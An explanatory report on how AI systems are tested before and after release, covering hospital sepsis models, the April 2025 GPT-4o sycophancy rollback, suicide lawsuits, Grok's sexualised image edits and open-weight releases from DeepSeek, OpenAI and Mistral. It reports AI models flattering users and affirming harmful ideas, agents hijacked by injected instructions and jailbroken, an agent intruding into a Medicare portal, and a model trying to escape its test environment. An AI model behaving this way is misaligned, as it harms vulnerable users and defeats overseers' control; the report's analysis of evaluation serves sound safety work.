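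Bayesian Health (2026), a competitor of Epic, announced on 12 May that the FDA had cleared its sepsis monitor, the first of its kind to run continuously. In an earlier study at five hospitals, patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on its alerts, according to CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis*. Clinicians chose which alerts to act on, so differences between the patients may explain part of the reduction. A hospital that buys the monitor still has to find out how many alerts its own staff will get.

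Buyers may soon have less information to start from. At the beginning of 2026, suppliers of certified health record software had to give customers details of their predictive tools, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a proposal from the federal health technology office (ASTP/ONC), would remove this AI "model card" requirement to reduce costs. An information sheet with accuracy figures, which Epic had given its customers, helped the Michigan researchers show that Epic's model fell short.

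Professional guidance puts much of the work on hospitals. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health organisations and technology companies, issued voluntary guidance. They advise hospitals to ask suppliers for test results, check that the results apply to their own patients, monitor tools after installation and report safety problems confidentially.

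Chang and colleagues found that 74% of hospitals using predictive AI made more than one group accountable for evaluating it, most often a special committee or the heads of departments. Different groups may notice different problems, but each may assume that another is watching the alerts. Warnings can get lost between them, as they did at OpenAI before the attack on Hugging Face. A hospital can reduce this risk by naming one person who receives the monthly results and can switch the model off.

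### Small hospitals and shared laboratories

Local validation requires enough patients as well as money. Mass General Brigham trained its version of the Epic model on about 250,000 visits. Its two critical access hospitals together had 11,215 visits during the five-and-a-half-month test. At that rate, one hospital of that size would need about 20 years to collect 250,000.

Those two hospitals also had only 102 sepsis cases, an average of 51 each. If a hospital tests a model on 51 cases and the model catches 60% of them, the true detection rate could be from about 47% to 73%. To narrow this to five percentage points either way, the hospital would need about 370 cases, which would take more than three years to collect, and Epic might replace the model in that time.

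The Coalition for Health AI has promoted shared "assurance laboratories" that would test systems for many hospitals at once. A laboratory could pool patient data from dozens of small hospitals and employ statisticians whom none of them could afford. It could also help hospitals choose between competing products by testing them on the same patients.

But a laboratory can't reproduce every hospital's routines, such as how soon blood counts come back or who responds to an alert at three in the morning. Results from laboratories at large academic hospitals might also be misleading elsewhere, since Epic's first version did worse with sicker patients. And if developers choose and pay the laboratory, it will have the same conflict of interest as a bond-rating agency.

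The testing is probably best divided between a shared laboratory and the hospital. The laboratory can measure accuracy and bias, which takes many cases, and the hospital can then run the model silently for a few weeks to set the threshold and count the alerts. This second test is much easier for a small hospital, because alerts are far more common than sepsis. If the model flags 18% of 1,000 patients, the hospital knows the true alert rate to within about 2.4 percentage points. Small hospitals would still need technical help, which the developer could reasonably include in the price.

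### Federal agencies and firms that use AI agents

American federal agencies have a clearer duty to test AI than private hospitals do. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI before they use it. AI is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety. The test has to reflect the conditions the agency expects in real use. If the agency can't inspect the model, it has to test the AI another way, for example by putting questions to it and examining the answers.

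A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs may therefore have to test a model that a private hospital can use without testing. But the agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirement, so how much testing is required depends partly on how often officials grant waivers. The requirement also does not provide small agencies with the staff to test models well.

Private firms that adopt AI agents have more freedom, though they have duties under laws such as the European Union's AI Act. National cybersecurity agencies issued joint guidance on agents in May 2026, but firms can still decide how thoroughly they test.

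Firms can use silent mode too. An agent that handles refunds, for example, could propose a decision on each case while an employee makes the real one, and the firm could compare the two. This works less well for longer tasks, because each step an agent takes changes what it sees next. For those tasks, the firm needs a copy of its systems in which the agent can act without affecting customers, with the same permissions it will have in real use.

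A trial of ordinary size would still miss rare failures. If a firm sees no serious error in 3,000 independent tasks, it can conclude only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000, by the rule of three. An agent that handles 10,000 tasks a month could then make up to ten such errors a month. The firm also needs to limit what the agent can do without approval, and to repeat its tests when the supplier changes the model. Mass General Brigham kept its sepsis model unchanged throughout the trial, but a firm that rents an agent over the internet may not control when the supplier updates it.

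## Consumers as the first to notice: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Consumers are the last to receive a model, and ChatGPT users get whatever version OpenAI supplies that day. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them far too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. The update had passed OpenAI's checks, but users noticed the problem almost immediately.

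### How the update passed

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how that happened.

In reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate the model's answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

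OpenAI then evaluated the combined model in four ways.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good, but no launch test measured sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to proceed |
| Hands-on testing by OpenAI's experts | How the model felt to use | Some testers thought it seemed slightly off |
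| A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, and patterns of use | Users liked the new version |

OpenAI launched the update because its metrics were good, despite the doubts of some expert testers. It later called this decision "the wrong call". The testers could object to the launch but could not stop it.

For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions to a handful for the A/B test. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH praised users too readily and did too much to keep conversations going.

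The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI acknowledges earlier discussions of the risk, so both accounts could be true if those discussions never led to a formal objection. Either way, OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

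### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a more worrying case, reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT provided them.

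By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days.

That was fast compared with the 54 days OpenAI took to notice its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal. But the late-March version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

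Some users had also noticed a change by March, when Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. OpenAI therefore had no routine way to find the private conversations that were doing more serious harm, though it responded within days to public complaints about silly flattery.

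### Why users can approve of a harmful model

People like praise, so training a model on their approval can teach it to praise them whether or not they deserve it. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes how a sycophantic model can "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" to look better without giving better answers. Ratings record only a user's first reaction, so an answer that points out a flaw in someone's business plan may get a thumbs-down even if it later saves them a lot of money.

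An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose a more flattering model raises satisfaction by one point out of 100 for 99.9% of users but lowers it by 50 points for the other 0.1%. Average satisfaction rises by about 0.95 points, so the flattering model scores higher in the trial. In practice the result could be even more misleading, because a person whose delusions the model confirms may give it the highest rating.

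Counting return visits has a similar problem, since people come back both to a useful tool and to one they depend on. In a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), 981 people used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This is a good reason not to treat frequent use as evidence that a model is good for people, though it does not prove that heavy use caused the harm, because lonely people may also use a chatbot more.

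A larger A/B test with the same measures would probably have favoured HH even more clearly. OpenAI needed a different measure, such as whether the model would contradict a user who was plainly wrong.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and explain the known limitations of smaller updates. For some releases, it planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model first and give feedback.

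Later models seem to have improved. In August 2025, OpenAI made the less flattering GPT-5 the default. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that it recognised mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT researchers also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, although the model still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

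It is harder to tell whether the new launch rules work. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour, but a model that exceeds its authorised limits is easier to recognise as dangerous than one that pleases its customers. A harder test would be a model that did very well with users and drew objections only from the tone team.

The commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI kept GPT-4o available in its consumer app until 13 February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, so some users stayed on the older model for six months after OpenAI had a safer one.

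### Distress among hundreds of millions of users

In October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the shares in the table below. The numbers of people are based on 800 million weekly users, and some people belong in more than one row.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people | Good answers on hard tests, previous GPT-5 → updated GPT-5 |
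|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 27% → 92% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 77% → 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 50% → 97% |

OpenAI wrote detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, had outside mental health experts review them, and used the descriptions to analyse a sample of real traffic. The company warns that the estimates may change a lot as its methods improve, because small measurement errors matter when a condition is so rare.

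For example, suppose 700 of every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 630 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, its estimate would be more than twice the true rate. The detector could also miss people who never put their distress into words.

The figures do not measure how many crises ChatGPT caused or made worse. Many of the people in distress would have been so anyway, and some may have received useful help. Some mental health professionals think OpenAI understates the risk, because 5% to 15% of people may be prone to delusional thinking. That estimate covers people who might be vulnerable, while OpenAI's covers people who show signs in a given week.

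OpenAI also measured most of the improvements itself. It estimates that the update reduced unsatisfactory answers in real use by 65% to 80%, judged against its own descriptions of a good answer. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o on more than 1,800 answers found a smaller reduction of 39% to 52%. Any two of these clinicians agreed on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so even careful scores in this area are uncertain.

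OpenAI needed its large user base to estimate these rates, but could have found the problem with far fewer people. At the rates it reports, a trial with 10,000 typical users would include about seven people a week with signs of psychosis or mania and 15 with signs of suicidal planning. Reviewers could have looked for those conversations in the A/B test of HH and checked how the model responded. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models.

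### The Raine lawsuit

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update. His parents' lawsuit therefore concerns the original launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 and OpenAI's later changes to its rules. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, encouraged him to hide his intentions from his family, and offered to draft a suicide note.

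The suit alleges that Altman moved the launch to an earlier date to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible" (Los Angeles Times, 2025). Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen’s Death, Parents Allege* reports the claim that OpenAI tested the model for only seven days and launched it one day before Google presented a new version of Gemini. Tech Justice Law, a legal group involved in suits against OpenAI, says the parents' lawyers expect to submit evidence that the company's safety team objected.

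Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint* also alleges that OpenAI weakened its rules on suicide. It says ChatGPT originally had to refuse conversations about it, and that five days before the launch OpenAI told the model to let users feel heard and never to end the conversation. This allegation matters as much as the one about time, because a longer test might not have helped if the testers were checking that the model followed a bad rule.

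OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company argues that Adam misused the product and broke its terms, which prohibit asking for advice on self-harm. OpenAI also says that the complaint quotes his conversations selectively, that he had described suicidal thoughts from the age of 11, and that he had told ChatGPT that people ignored him when he reached out to them. The family's lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act".

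Public evidence has not yet established how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o or whether more testing would have saved Adam. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge ordered 13 lawsuits, including the Raines', to be coordinated at the end of January 2026. In August, the court was still approving the plaintiffs' leadership team, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

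More suits have followed. On 14 October 2026, eight states accused OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and exposing children to harm, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026). OpenAI replied that it had introduced protections for different ages and would keep improving them.

A Lebanese couple also sued OpenAI over the death of their 15-year-old son in April 2026. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their claim that he asked ChatGPT about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI did not notify them. By then OpenAI had introduced alerts for parents. If the claim is true, the court will need to know whether those alerts covered his account and, if so, why they failed.

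### Tests with one question and tests with many

After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. According to the complaint, Adam was exchanging more than 300 messages a day with ChatGPT by April. A test consisting of one question and one graded answer would not reproduce this degradation.

Anthropic criticised such tests in a research paper on 13 November 2026. Kumari describes the paper's example of a user who wants help with a romance scam in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. The user claims to be looking for a partner for a recently widowed relative, and each question looks harmless unless the tester reads the whole conversation. Anthropic recommends having another AI model play the user and respond to each answer. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.

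Avoiding bad answers throughout a long conversation is a much stricter standard than avoiding them on single questions. A model that answers badly once in 100 replies passes 99% of single-question tests, but if its mistakes are independent, about 63% of its 100-reply conversations will contain at least one. Mistakes in real conversations may also cluster, because a model that has accepted a user's delusion early on may keep building on it.

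Anthropic also warns against judging a model by how often it refuses. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide at all would get a perfect refusal score but might fail someone who needs encouragement to seek help. This complicates the Raines' complaint about the old refusal rule, because OpenAI could have had a good reason to replace that rule and still have chosen a bad replacement.

Simulated conversations would have been a good way to catch HH's flattery before launch. They are less convincing as a substitute for months of contact with a lonely teenager, because a simulated user has no life outside the test. An AI model that grades the answers can also make mistakes, such as passing a harmful answer because it includes a warning.

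### Grok and people who never used it

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some did the same with pictures of children. Grok posted many of the results publicly, so the women in the pictures, other users and journalists could see what was happening.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later used a sample to estimate that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. It could do this because the images were public, whereas nobody outside OpenAI could have sampled private conversations with ChatGPT in the same way.

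On 9 January 2026, xAI limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, who could still make such pictures. The following week, the company said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

Regulators acted during the scandal. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. California's attorney general began an investigation two days later, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January.

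Testers could have discovered this harm before the public release. People had used other software to make fake nude pictures for years, and the requests to Grok were simple. A few testers with photographs of consenting adults could have checked within an hour whether Grok would digitally undress them.

### Where reports get lost

ChatGPT users can press the thumbs-down button, but in April 2025 those ratings helped train the model that caused the problem. A rating also gives little detail about what went wrong. Users who write to the company can explain more, as people did in March, but someone then has to recognise that many odd messages describe the same fault.

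Bug bounties work better for faults that a researcher can reproduce, and their rules determine which reports count. When OpenAI started its bounty in 2023, it paid for security flaws but excluded problems with the content of the model's answers, so a report of dangerous flattery would not have qualified. Anthropic's bounty for Fable 5 covered attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, which is also a different problem from a model harming a user who isn't trying to bypass them.

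Public incident databases can collect cases involving many companies. The AI Incident Database relies heavily on news reports, so it is likely to miss harms that journalists don't hear about, and it cannot make a developer investigate. Much of what the public knows about ChatGPT and mental health came from reporters, who found nearly 50 cases of people having crises during conversations with it. Nine of those people were hospitalized, and three died. Without the developer's records, neither reporters nor database users can tell how common such cases are.

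*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system for reporting AI flaws, similar to the one that security researchers use for software. Researchers would report flaws in a standard form. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept reports of a wide range of flaws, and would promise not to punish people who look for them in good faith. A coordination centre would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect, since the same trick often works on several models.

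This would help with two common problems: a researcher may not report a flaw for fear of losing an account or being sued, and a company that fixes a flaw may not tell its competitors. It would help less with users who don't know that anything is wrong. Someone who believes ChatGPT has revealed a cosmic secret will not report a fault, so a family member or doctor needs a way to report it too.

### Is release a fair test?

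OpenAI defends learning from release by saying that its evaluations will not catch everything and that "real-world use helps us spot problems", especially subtle ones such as changes in tone. The April update partly supports this, since users found in a weekend a problem that OpenAI's formal checks had missed, and OpenAI could undo the update within about a day of deciding to.

OpenAI had not told users what to watch for. It did not announce the update proactively, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. Hundreds of millions of people, including teenagers and people in crisis, got the update without being asked, whereas the 981 people in the MIT study had signed up for research.

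Some of the danger was already known. Around 2020, Gretchen Krueger, then a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested how the company's technology answered questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. It sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She says some of the later harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". A developer has a much weaker case for learning from the public when its own staff have already described the risks.

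An opt-in phase is fairer, though the volunteers may not include the people most at risk. OpenAI could partly make up for this by having clinicians review simulated crises, then releasing the update gradually while checking for signs of distress as well as approval. This would delay an update by days or weeks, which seems a minor drawback when the update changes a chatbot's personality.

Users' consent would still not have been enough in the case of Grok, because the women and children in the photographs had not agreed to anything, and many may never have used Grok.

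## Models anyone can download: DeepSeek, gpt-oss and Mistral

OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update because every copy of the model ran on servers it controlled. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable computers can download the model, run it and change it. The developer can't take those copies back or see what people do with them.

Publishing the weights also removes the later steps of a staged release. Security firms, hospitals, teenagers and criminals can all get the model on the same day, so there is no small first group that could find problems and delay wider release. Any test meant to affect the release has to happen before publication. After that, testers can only warn people about the model, help them protect themselves, or help improve its successor.

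### DeepSeek: government tests after release

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open model R1 in January 2025. The American testing centre, then called CAISI, published an evaluation of R1 and two later DeepSeek models on 30 September. By then, downloads of DeepSeek's models from sharing platforms had risen nearly 1,000% since January, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

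The centre compared the three models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The largest differences were in security. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

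These results are most useful to a company that wants to build a product on DeepSeek, because its customers or outside attackers may try the same jailbreaks. They are less useful for judging the risk from criminals who download the weights, because those criminals can retrain the model instead of jailbreaking it.

The centre had an interest in the outcome, because its duties include keeping America ahead in AI. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". Part of the security gap may also have come from filters, which developers can add around models they host. Three of the four American models were available only as hosted services, and the fourth was OpenAI's open model gpt-oss.

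The centre's next DeepSeek evaluation, published on 1 May 2026, covered DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in five fields, including these:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity exercises (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Moving software to another programming language (PortBench) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
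| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |

The centre combined the results using a method from educational testing. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ converts any number into a probability. On the centre's scale, an extra 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should therefore succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

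V4 matched American models released about two months earlier, according to DeepSeek's own figures. The centre judged it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The centre committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and used some tasks that are not public. This makes its estimate more convincing than DeepSeek's, because a developer can choose the tests on which its model looks best.

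But the eight-month gap depends on how the centre weighted the tests. Each field counted for one-fifth of the total, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning had only one benchmark each, so two tests on which DeepSeek did badly made up 40% of the result. With more weight on science and mathematics, the gap would have been smaller. The centre also estimated the cybersecurity score from only part of the exercises.

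The 2026 evaluation covered only capability and cost. It had no results on hijacking or jailbreaks, so a company choosing a model could not use it to check whether DeepSeek had fixed the problems of 2025. The following month, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing on leading models.

The centre did not need DeepSeek's agreement to test V4. It ran the model on rented cloud computers and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that its setup was correct. The British institute could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 without the developer's agreement.

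### gpt-oss: a worst-case test before publication

OpenAI published gpt-oss in two sizes in August 2025. Before the release, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether hostile users could train the larger version to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

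OpenAI's researchers acted as attackers and trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They gave the model web browsing and trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises. They kept the resulting models private.

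The modified models still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the High level. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss would not reach that level even if an attacker had OpenAI's own training tools. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored about as well. Wallace and colleagues accept that gpt-oss may have added slightly to what open models could do in biology. They write that their results contributed to the decision to release the models.

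This kind of test suits open models because it does not assume that any safeguard will last. A test of refusals shows how the published version behaves, but not what someone could turn it into. OpenAI's test was limited by what OpenAI knew how to do in August 2025, and attackers can use better training methods and software on the same weights for years afterwards. If OpenAI finds that it has underestimated a hosted model, it can restrict access, as it did with Astra in August 2026, but it can't do that with gpt-oss.

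Open models have since become much stronger. The centre estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about as capable as GPT-5. Even the modified gpt-oss was less capable than o3, which is older than GPT-5. OpenAI's finding that gpt-oss was safe enough to publish is therefore no evidence about the safety of the open models of 2026.

The comparison with other open models also becomes a weaker argument each time a developer uses it. If every new open model is 5% more capable than the last, each release is a small advance, but 14 of them nearly double the starting level. A fixed limit such as OpenAI's High level avoids this problem because it stays the same however many similar models exist.

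### Mistral Large 4: a preview before the weights

The French company Mistral tested Mistral Large 4 on real users before it published the weights. It opened a preview on its own servers on 6 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights on 27 October. According to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*, Mistral would monitor use of the preview and automatically block malicious requests. Selected security companies and state authorities would get separate, private access to test the model's cyber abilities more deeply. Their version had fewer safety restrictions, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

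The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October, two days late and 23 days after the preview began, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. Outsiders therefore had time to test the model before the weights were released. CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users* reports that, according to Mistral, testing with governments and corporate users helped improve the model's performance. Mistral's statement gives little information about what the state authorities found or whether their findings could have delayed publication. Mistral had announced the release date before the authorities finished testing.

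Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, also tested the preview during its first days. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* reports that the preview scored 82% on a test of finding and repairing real software flaws, the highest of any model listed. It scored 50 on the firm's broader cyber index, below the 56 scored by MiMo-V2.6-Pro, an open model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. An attacker could therefore already download a model with a higher overall cyber score, though it did worse on the software flaw test.

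Mistral kept training the model during the preview, so people tested a version that was not quite the final one, according to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*. The published model had three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which Mistral says improved its coding and defensive cyber skills, according to iXBT's *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). This made the preview a weaker safety test, especially because those skills most needed testing. Mistral could have stopped training earlier and given the testers the finished model for the last week or two, but the model would then have been somewhat weaker or released later.

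The preview was also unlikely to reveal much about misuse, because a criminal had little reason to use a monitored service when an unmonitored copy was due in three weeks. Mistral could learn how ordinary customers used the model and where it failed them, but it would have needed testers who imitated attackers to learn how the model could be misused.

Mistral reports that the published model refuses 96.6% of malicious requests on average across three public tests, the highest figure for any open model. It fails to refuse about one in 29. On a hosted service, the developer may notice someone who keeps rewording a forbidden request and can close the account. Nobody monitors the requests when the same person runs the model at home or in a rented data centre. The figure also applies only to the model as published, and the licence allows users to train it further. Mistral has promised to publish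 details of its safety tests. A worst-case test like OpenAI's would be more informative than the refusal rate.

Mistral concedes that the model could make real attacks easier, but argues for publishing it because defenders need the same abilities. Security teams often have to prove that a flaw is real in order to repair it, and closed models may refuse to help. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0% and 1% on the test where Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, because they declined some of the tasks. ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk* reports Mistral's view that defenders should not have to face such refusals while attackers jailbreak the same models.

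A request to prove that a software flaw is real may look the same whether it comes from the software's owner or from a thief, which is a problem for defenders. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme deals with this by checking who the user is, but a downloaded model can assess only the request.

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, also said that the model had tried to go beyond its test environment and that Mistral had expected and prevented this. Mistral has given too little detail to compare this with the behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. After publication, every organisation that runs Mistral Large 4 as an agent has to provide its own containment, and many will have less experience doing so than Mistral.

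### Who tests the downloaded copies

Few people can run this model themselves. It has about a trillion parameters, and Mistral's examples all use eight specialised processors. Many users will therefore rent it from a hosting company, which can monitor requests and block customers much as the developer of a closed model can. Mistral's licence requires anyone who offers the model as a service to get a separate commercial licence, so Mistral could require hosts to test and monitor it, though a criminal with enough hardware to run the model would ignore such terms.

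Companies that host these models mostly leave the testing to others. The chip company Nvidia offers an earlier Mistral model and, in *mistralai / mistral-large-3-675b-instruct-2512*, tells customers that they need to do additional testing with data from their own use. It lists the test data as undisclosed and refers readers to Mistral for benchmark results. In its download catalogue, Nvidia makes users responsible for adding safeguards before they deploy the model. Mistral also hosts models whose training it did not control. Cybernews reports that it began offering other companies' models in August, and Mistral AI's *Changelog* lists several from the Chinese company Z.ai.

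Mistral gives its customers similar responsibilities. It warned that the safeguards on its hosted service do not automatically come with the weights of Large 4, so firms that run the model themselves have to build their own. ConductAtlas' *Mistral Medium 3.5 Model Card*, which summarises the documentation for another Mistral model, notes that Mistral sets no minimum standard for these safeguards and lets the adopting organisation decide what is adequate. A firm that trains the model further has more to check, because the developer's test results may no longer apply.

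Developers and hosts tell adopting organisations to do this testing, but there is much less evidence that the organisations do it. Many American hospitals had not checked most of their models for bias, even though those models are usually far simpler than open chatbots. A small software company that downloads an open chatbot probably has fewer staff for testing than a hospital does, and less reason to think anyone will ask for the results.

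Governments and researchers do test open models. Besides the American centre, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is testing open and closed models to understand their cyber abilities, according to Mistral. ITPro has reported on tests in which open models from Meta, OpenAI, Google and Mistral were all seriously vulnerable to jailbreaks. But the American government's new pre-release review reportedly leaves out open models, even though testing before release matters most for them.

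Outside tests can also cover a different system from the one people run. In MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*, an older Mistral model got the second-highest of five safety ratings for its answers in French, but the rating covers the model together with a filter on its output. Someone who downloads only the weights does not get the filter, so they can't be certain from the rating how the model behaves alone.

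### Outside scrutiny and loss of control

Open weights give all independent evaluators white-box access, which they would have to negotiate for at OpenAI or Anthropic. Evaluators can also repeat an experiment as often as they can afford to and publish without asking permission. If two groups disagree, a third can run the same test on the same model. This is a large advantage over closed models, which only a few selected evaluators can access, sometimes for only three days.

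Evaluators still don't get the training data, earlier checkpoints or the developer's records of internal use. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring by working inside the company, and could not have found it by studying published weights.

Scrutiny also does less good when nobody can fix every copy of a model. Anthropic could fix the weakness that Amazon found in Fable 5 for all users at once. If researchers find a similar weakness in Mistral Large 4, Mistral can publish a better version and correct its hosted service, and careful firms will update. But the old weights will still be available, and people who want to exploit the weakness will keep them.

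For some customers, this permanence is the main attraction. Nolan (2026) writes in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching it to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. They have reason to worry after the shutdown of Fable 5 in June. Stock told reporters that once the model is out, "it’s impossible to contain access", which applies to criminals as well as to hospitals that depend on the model.

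The benefits of publishing a model probably outweigh the risks if it stays well below dangerous levels even after skilled people have tried to make it more harmful. The evidence for this has to be stronger than for a hosted release, because nobody can correct a mistake after publication. A developer could reasonably finish training, give outside testers both the final model and a maliciously trained version, and set the publication date only after the testers report. This would delay the release by some weeks. Mistral set the publication date for Mistral Large 4 before outside testers had reported.

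## China's test before release to the public

China requires a safety assessment by law for certain services offered to the public, whereas American and British government testers need a developer's agreement to examine a model before its release. The Chinese requirement comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for people in mainland China. The measures exclude research and development, as well as systems that an organisation uses only internally.

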